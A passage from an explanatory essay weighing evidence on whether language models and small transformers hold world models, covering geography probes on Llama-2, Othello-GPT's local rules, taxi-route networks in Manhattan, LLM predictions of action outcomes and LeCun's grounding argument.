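A predictor can get a very high R² by locating places only roughly. If it is given only each place's country and uses the average position of that country's places as its estimate, it reaches 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the Llama-2 probes. Within countries, Llama-2's estimates correlate only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The probe also failed badly when Barenholtz left a continent out of its training data. With the Americas missing, half its longitude estimates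 for American places were off by more than 150 degrees. This test is harsh because the probe has to extrapolate far beyond its training data, but a probe reading a true world map should have done better.

Another of his results is evidence for the map. He removed from the activations everything that could be predicted from a place's country and fitted a new probe to the rest. The within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53, presumably because the original probe had been fitted mainly to get countries right, where nearly all the error lies. After he also removed what the averaged word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39, so Llama-2 encodes some geography within countries that these simple associations do not account for. Barenholtz himself says that his results do not show that LLMs lack world models, and he tested nothing larger than the 7B model.

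### Is a map made from statistics still a map?

It may seem that if word associations explain the probe scores, there is no map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a reason to doubt this. They start from the assumption that how often two words occur together depends, apart from how common each word is, only on the distance between the things they name:

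P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(d)

P(i, j) is how often words i and j appear near each other, P(i) and P(j) are how common they are, and C is a function of the distance d. For months, d is the time between them. Karkada and colleagues checked that real text roughly fits this pattern, then proved what embeddings trained on such text must look like. If x is a month's position in the year, running from −1 to 1, its vector is proportional to

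[a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), …]

The first two numbers put the twelve months on a circle in the right order. The later ones add finer detail, but more faintly, because the weights a₁, a₂ and so on get smaller. Similar waves arise for years and places, and a linear probe can combine them to recover a date or a coordinate. This would also explain why Barenholtz's probes found continents and countries much more easily than positions within a country.

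The researchers then deleted every sentence that mentions two months together. The months still formed a circle, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. The arrangement comes from the seasons, which affect what people write, so it doesn't depend on any particular set of word pairs.

One view is that a map learned from statistics is still a map. The statistics reflect the world's structure because people write about the world, so a network that recovers that structure has learned something true. Surveyors also work from measurements that merely correlate with where things are. Marcus holds that it isn't a map until something can reason with it. A file of word vectors contains approximate coordinates for thousands of cities, but nothing in the file can use them to work out whether Newark is off the coast of the United States.

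The first view seems right about where a map can come from, and Marcus seems right that a readable coordinate isn't enough. The model also has to use it, and the evidence that LLMs do is limited. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports that editing the spatial representations of two small language models changed their predictions of which country a city is in. Moving a city's representation towards its true location made one model's predictions more accurate. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that editing newer models' activations also changes their answers to spatial problems, but describes the representations as fragmented and "weakly integrated into decision-making". Neither result shows the flexible reasoning that Marcus asks for.

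### Othello-GPT's local rules

There is much better evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, but in 2024 researchers in Neel Nanda's training programme found that the network computes the board in an untidy way. A person would replay the game move by move. An eight-layer network cannot do that for a game of up to 60 moves, because it has only eight steps of computation to work out each new board. It can use its activations from earlier moves, but a board finished in a later layer is not available to the earlier layers that need it.

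The group's best guess was that the network instead adds up a large number of local rules, a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in the second layer, for example, shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is often right, since a disc on A4 may well have trapped the discs beside it. It is wrong if those discs belonged to the other side and the move didn't trap them, and then neurons in later layers have to correct it. The rule also applies only to those squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs its own rule.

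Other neurons compute legal moves from the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For about three-quarters of them, the group found neurons in three later layers that almost perfectly detect either the pattern itself or a small set of patterns for the same move.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the state of the board. In the sixth layer, trees described 913 of 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. The move's probability fell about twice as much when its legality depended on that pattern as when it depended on a different one. The effect was often partial, so other mechanisms must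 contribute. Singh and colleagues mention circuits that pass changes of ownership from move to move and do not fit the rule-based description.

These findings partly support the sceptics. The network has hundreds of local rules for trapping discs, which overlap and sometimes go wrong, while a person who knows Othello has one. This counts against Ng's claim that the network had discovered the rules of the game. Local rules like these might also fail in situations that the network's training never covered, a weakness that Vafa and colleagues later tested for.

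But the rules are not surface statistics in the relevant sense, because they take in facts about squares, such as whether B4 is occupied, and together they produce a board that is almost always correct. The network also uses that board to compute its moves, as Li and colleagues showed by editing the board into positions that no legal game can reach. The board is therefore more than a correlation visible to researchers. This evidence doesn't show how general the method for computing the board is.

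In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that this mixture is normal. Memorised fragments, crude heuristics and more general mechanisms coexist in the same model, so they recommend asking which of these the model uses for a given task. That advice fits the evidence better than a single verdict on LLMs would, since Llama-2 may have a usable map of countries but only spelling cues for the Bronx.

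### Map users and mapmakers

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, asks how much understanding we could justifiably attribute to Othello-GPT if it represents the board and uses that representation.

Wu imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes that nobody has asked for before. Both then receive reports about a new set of connections between the places, covering all 15 possible pairs. One system draws a new map from the reports, but the other keeps its old map because it has no procedure for making one. The two systems would have given identical answers to every question about the old map, so no such question could have revealed this difference.

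Wu applies this to Ng's claim. The interventions justify saying that Othello-GPT has acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, and Wu accepts the claim if that is what Ng means by understanding. The experiments do not show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples, or choose which moves to try in order to learn them. Training produced the representation of the board, but the trained network may be unable to produce a new one. As Wu acknowledges, Ng never said it could, though the phrase "world model" can easily suggest that it can.

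Wu cites some evidence that AI systems have this ability. In the ARC puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids and must find the rule that connects them. Some successful entries have a language model propose candidate programs, check each one against the examples and run one that fits. Wu credits the whole system, including the search and the checking, with finding the rule, because the results do not show how much the language model could do alone.

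## Can a model trained on text predict the results of actions?

Under LeCun's definition, a world model predicts the next state after an imagined action, so a board or map that can be read from a model's activations is not enough to show that it has one. He does not seem to have replied directly to the Othello-GPT or Llama-2 experiments, and his answers to critics are more general.

On 25 November 2023, LeCun had a public exchange with Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks neural networks perform so well that they must understand what they are talking about. According to Marcus, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, LeCun argued, as Marcus does, that LLMs approximate well when they have vast amounts of data but understand things superficially at best. Marcus was keen to show he had an eminent ally, so he may have overstated how closely LeCun agreed with him.

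In the December 2025 debate, Adam Brown pointed to Math Olympiad problems that LLMs had solved without seeing them in training, and to circuits for mathematics that nobody had programmed. According to The Decoder, LeCun agreed that LLMs have superhuman knowledge in text form, but replied that no robot can yet clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher. His reply was about acting in the physical world, whereas Brown was talking about what goes on inside a network. Experiments on simpler worlds, where every action has a known result, come closer to testing LeCun's claim.

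### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, then a list of compass directions. Each turn is an action that changes the taxi's position, so a network that had learned the map could work out the result of any turn.

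The researchers trained separate networks on shortest routes, on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and on random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost every time. Between new pairs of places, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy.

A model's legal moves can be weak evidence that it has a world model, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

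They therefore tested whether the networks treat two histories alike when both lead to the same state. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any series of turns that is legal after one is legal after the other. For each such pair, they looked for continuations that the network accepted after one route and rejected after the other, counting a turn as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1%. A perfect network would have no such continuations and would score 1. They also tested the converse, whether the network accepts a continuation from one state and rejects it from another when it is legal only from the first.

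Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones, chosen either at random or because the network assigned them the lowest probability.

| Training routes | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours | Valid routes, 75% least-likely detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
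| Altered shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% | 51% |

The network trained on shortest routes was very fragile. Replacing 1% of its turns at random cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets where it could and added false ones only when a route required them. The resulting map included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map was much cleaner, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors.

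They found a similar contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games usually treated two openings alike if they led to the same board, and it played near-perfect games even with detours. The network trained on championship games failed on most pairs of openings and broke down as soon as detours began. Yet the two had done about equally well on legal moves and probes. The networks probably learned more from random data because skilled games and direct routes leave out most possible actions. People also write for a purpose, so text may have similar gaps, although an LLM's training data is far more varied than a list of taxi routes.

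Vafa and colleagues also tested LLMs on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full seating arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could follow. It scored only 0.21 on a measure of whether a model treats identical states alike.

### A good map and a poor sense of position

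Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk network has a much better internal map than its routes suggest. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from its destination. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 test cases. It chose that turn in none of the cases without the edit, and in 8% when they used a random intersection instead.

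To test for streets, the researchers inserted the representation of an intersection, gave the network a turn, and measured which intersection's representation grew the most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the intersection at the other end, out of more than 4,500 candidates. This comes close to LeCun's definition, since the network combines a state with an action to get the next state. But it does this for a turn it has already read, whereas planning would require imagining several turns and comparing where they lead. The network seems to choose its direction with an internal compass that points to the destination. Removing the compass left its turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant places.

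Beckmann and colleagues trace the network's errors to failures in how it represents the taxi's location. The representations of different intersections overlap, so when the signal for the current one weakens, the network can choose a turn as if the taxi were at another. This happens most when a taxi on a long ride is still far from its destination, a situation that is very rare in the training data. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the share of ordinary test rides with no illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%. With detours, success rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

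Vafa and colleagues were right that the networks trained on shortest routes had poor maps. In one of them, probes could predict the next intersection for only 23.5% of turns, compared with 89.2% in the random-walk network. But the strange map the researchers drew came from the random-walk network, the only one that had learned the streets well.

One result favours LeCun's approach of making predictions within a representation. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller random-walk networks, one of which had also learned to predict its own next internal state. That network scored 94.8% on streets, against 81.9% for the other, but their success rates under detours were similar, at 78.5% and 77.5%.

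### New tasks for trained networks

A network may use a state representation for the task it trained on and still fail to use it for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised an "inductive bias probe" to test for this. Unlike the probes described so far, it doesn't read activations. It tests what a network learns from a small amount of new data:

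1. Give every possible state, such as each Othello board, a random label of 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network, meaning train it further, on a few games with these labels.
3. See how it labels other games.
4. Repeat with many random labellings, and check whether games that reach the same board get the same label and games that reach different boards tend to get different ones.

For Othello, a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A network with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to rely on the board in new tasks. The trained networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves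 right.

They also trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they fitted a predictor to the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search recovered Newton's law.

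That comparison may be too strict a test of the network. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. Representing the mass would therefore do little to help a network that is given only positions, and those positions may contain little information about it. The Othello result doesn't have this problem, since the moves determine the board. But it concerns what a network learns next, and is compatible with the earlier finding that Othello-GPT uses the board to choose its moves.

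In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) offer some evidence that Othello-GPT also represents the rules for changing the board. They fed it games containing three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing where no disc is trapped, and playing a move that only the opponent could make. Linear probes accurately separated legal moves from illegal ones and also distinguished the three kinds.

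Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from each move to the next, relative to what is normal at that stage of a game. The shifts tend to be smaller after an illegal move than before it. The detector's AUROC was about 0.68, meaning it scores a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This signal is weak, and they leave open whether it has any causal role. Recognising that a move broke the rules is also easier than predicting the board that a legal move would produce.

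### Asking LLMs what happens next

The most direct test is to describe a situation and an action to an LLM and ask for the result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Word to World*, using text-based simulations, including household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. They counted a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the simulator's next output. The table shows the models' scores after they had seen three examples, and the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a small LLM, after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of recorded interactions.

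| Simulation | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 67% | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 49% | 73% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 44% | 49% | 70.6% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 66% | 57% | 79.1% |

These scores rule out the strongest version of LeCun's claim, that LLMs cannot predict the results of actions at all. The scores also depend partly on answer format. GPT-5 scored 35% on household tasks without examples and higher with three, which are unlikely to have taught it how households work. On text adventures, a correct prediction counts as an error if its wording differs from the expected answer.

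The small LLM's predictions were also good enough to act on. Li, Wang and colleagues let other LLMs attempt tasks inside its simulation, then replayed their actions in the original simulation. On household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 62% for agents that worked directly in the original. In online shopping, where the model has to invent plausible search results, the figures were 20% and 30%. In the household simulation, an agent could therefore use a fine-tuned LLM for the kind of planning LeCun has in mind.

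Real software is harder to predict. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) tested how well models could predict what a terminal, phone app, website or other program would show after an action. Another LLM compared each prediction with the real output and scored it for accuracy, consistency and other qualities. GPT-5.4 averaged 58 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 57. The team's own model, which had trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions, reached only 59. But in a separate experiment, some of what a model learned carried over to other domains. Further training on terminals alone raised its score on terminals by 14 points, and its scores on web search and software engineering by about 12 each.

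Other results look worse for LLMs. In *World of Workflows* (2026), leading models were less than 30% accurate at predicting which database entries an action would change in a business system. Many of those changes follow from hidden rules, so the models may have lacked the information they needed. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a test of reasoning several steps ahead in physical settings, where leading models scored near chance and people were highly accurate. That gap fits LeCun's view much better than the database result does.

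### Does a capable agent need a world model?

LeCun says that agents built on LLMs go straight from a situation to an action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if such an agent is good enough at a wide range of tasks, its choices contain a world model that others can extract.

For example, suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. An agent must press it 100 times and can choose between two goals, having the door open at most k times or having it open more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching at about 70. Varying k to find where the agent switches therefore gives an estimate of the probability. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the rules of the whole environment.

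If P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.1 for an ideal agent (δ = 0) and at most 0.14 for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.5). There is no such guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate results.

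The proof assumes a finite world with fixed rules, in which the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. LLM agents fit these assumptions badly because they usually pick their outputs partly at random, see only part of a website or computer system, and can do things that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of their world. Agents that choose at random must succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent for the extended theorem to apply, and every state must still be reachable from every other.

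Richens and colleagues tested their method on a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the rules with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's conditions may be stricter than necessary. To apply the theorem to an LLM agent, researchers would still have to measure how well the agent achieves suitable goals in a particular environment. Success at software tasks, for example, would be evidence that the agent has a model of software, but not that it has a model of a kitchen. The theorem also doesn't show whether the agent uses its model to plan.

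### The pushed table and the grounding argument

If LeCun is right about grounding, some gaps in a model's knowledge should remain no matter how much text it is trained on. He gave an example in a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*: when someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. He believed no text explains this, because it is too obvious to write down, and predicted that a model trained only on text would never learn it.

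Chatbots now answer this question correctly, but that is weaker evidence against LeCun than it seems, because transcripts of the interview contain the answer and the leading models also train on images. The Qwen Team credit training on images for the slight lead of some rival models at simulating apps, websites and desktops. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61 on this, and the Qwen Team's own model scored 60. A fairer test would be to give text-only models many unfamiliar arrangements of objects and ask them what moves.

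The household simulations come closer to such a test, because Qwen2.5-7B takes only text. It learned from written records to predict the results of actions almost perfectly, without seeing anything or acting itself. This is evidence against the claim that a model must perceive or act to learn the effects of actions. But in these simulations a cup is just in a cupboard or on a table, with no exact position, weight or speed, so the result does not address LeCun's doubts about shape and motion.

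LeCun also distinguishes the physical world from the world of symbols. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports him saying in July 2026 that LLMs handle sequences of symbols well, and that this explains their success in mathematics and programming. The distinction is reasonable, but running a command changes the state of a computer, and an LLM that correctly predicts the result has predicted the effect of an action. So if LeCun denies that LLMs can predict the effects of actions, he must limit that claim to the physical world to be consistent.

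LeCun's remaining evidence is that robotics and driving are still hard. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, so loading a dishwasher is the better example, although LeCun can still object that a person learns to drive in about 20 hours. A robot that cannot load a dishwasher may lack a good model of how plates behave, but it may also have clumsy hands, poor vision or too little practice. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to test the robot's predictions separately from its movements.
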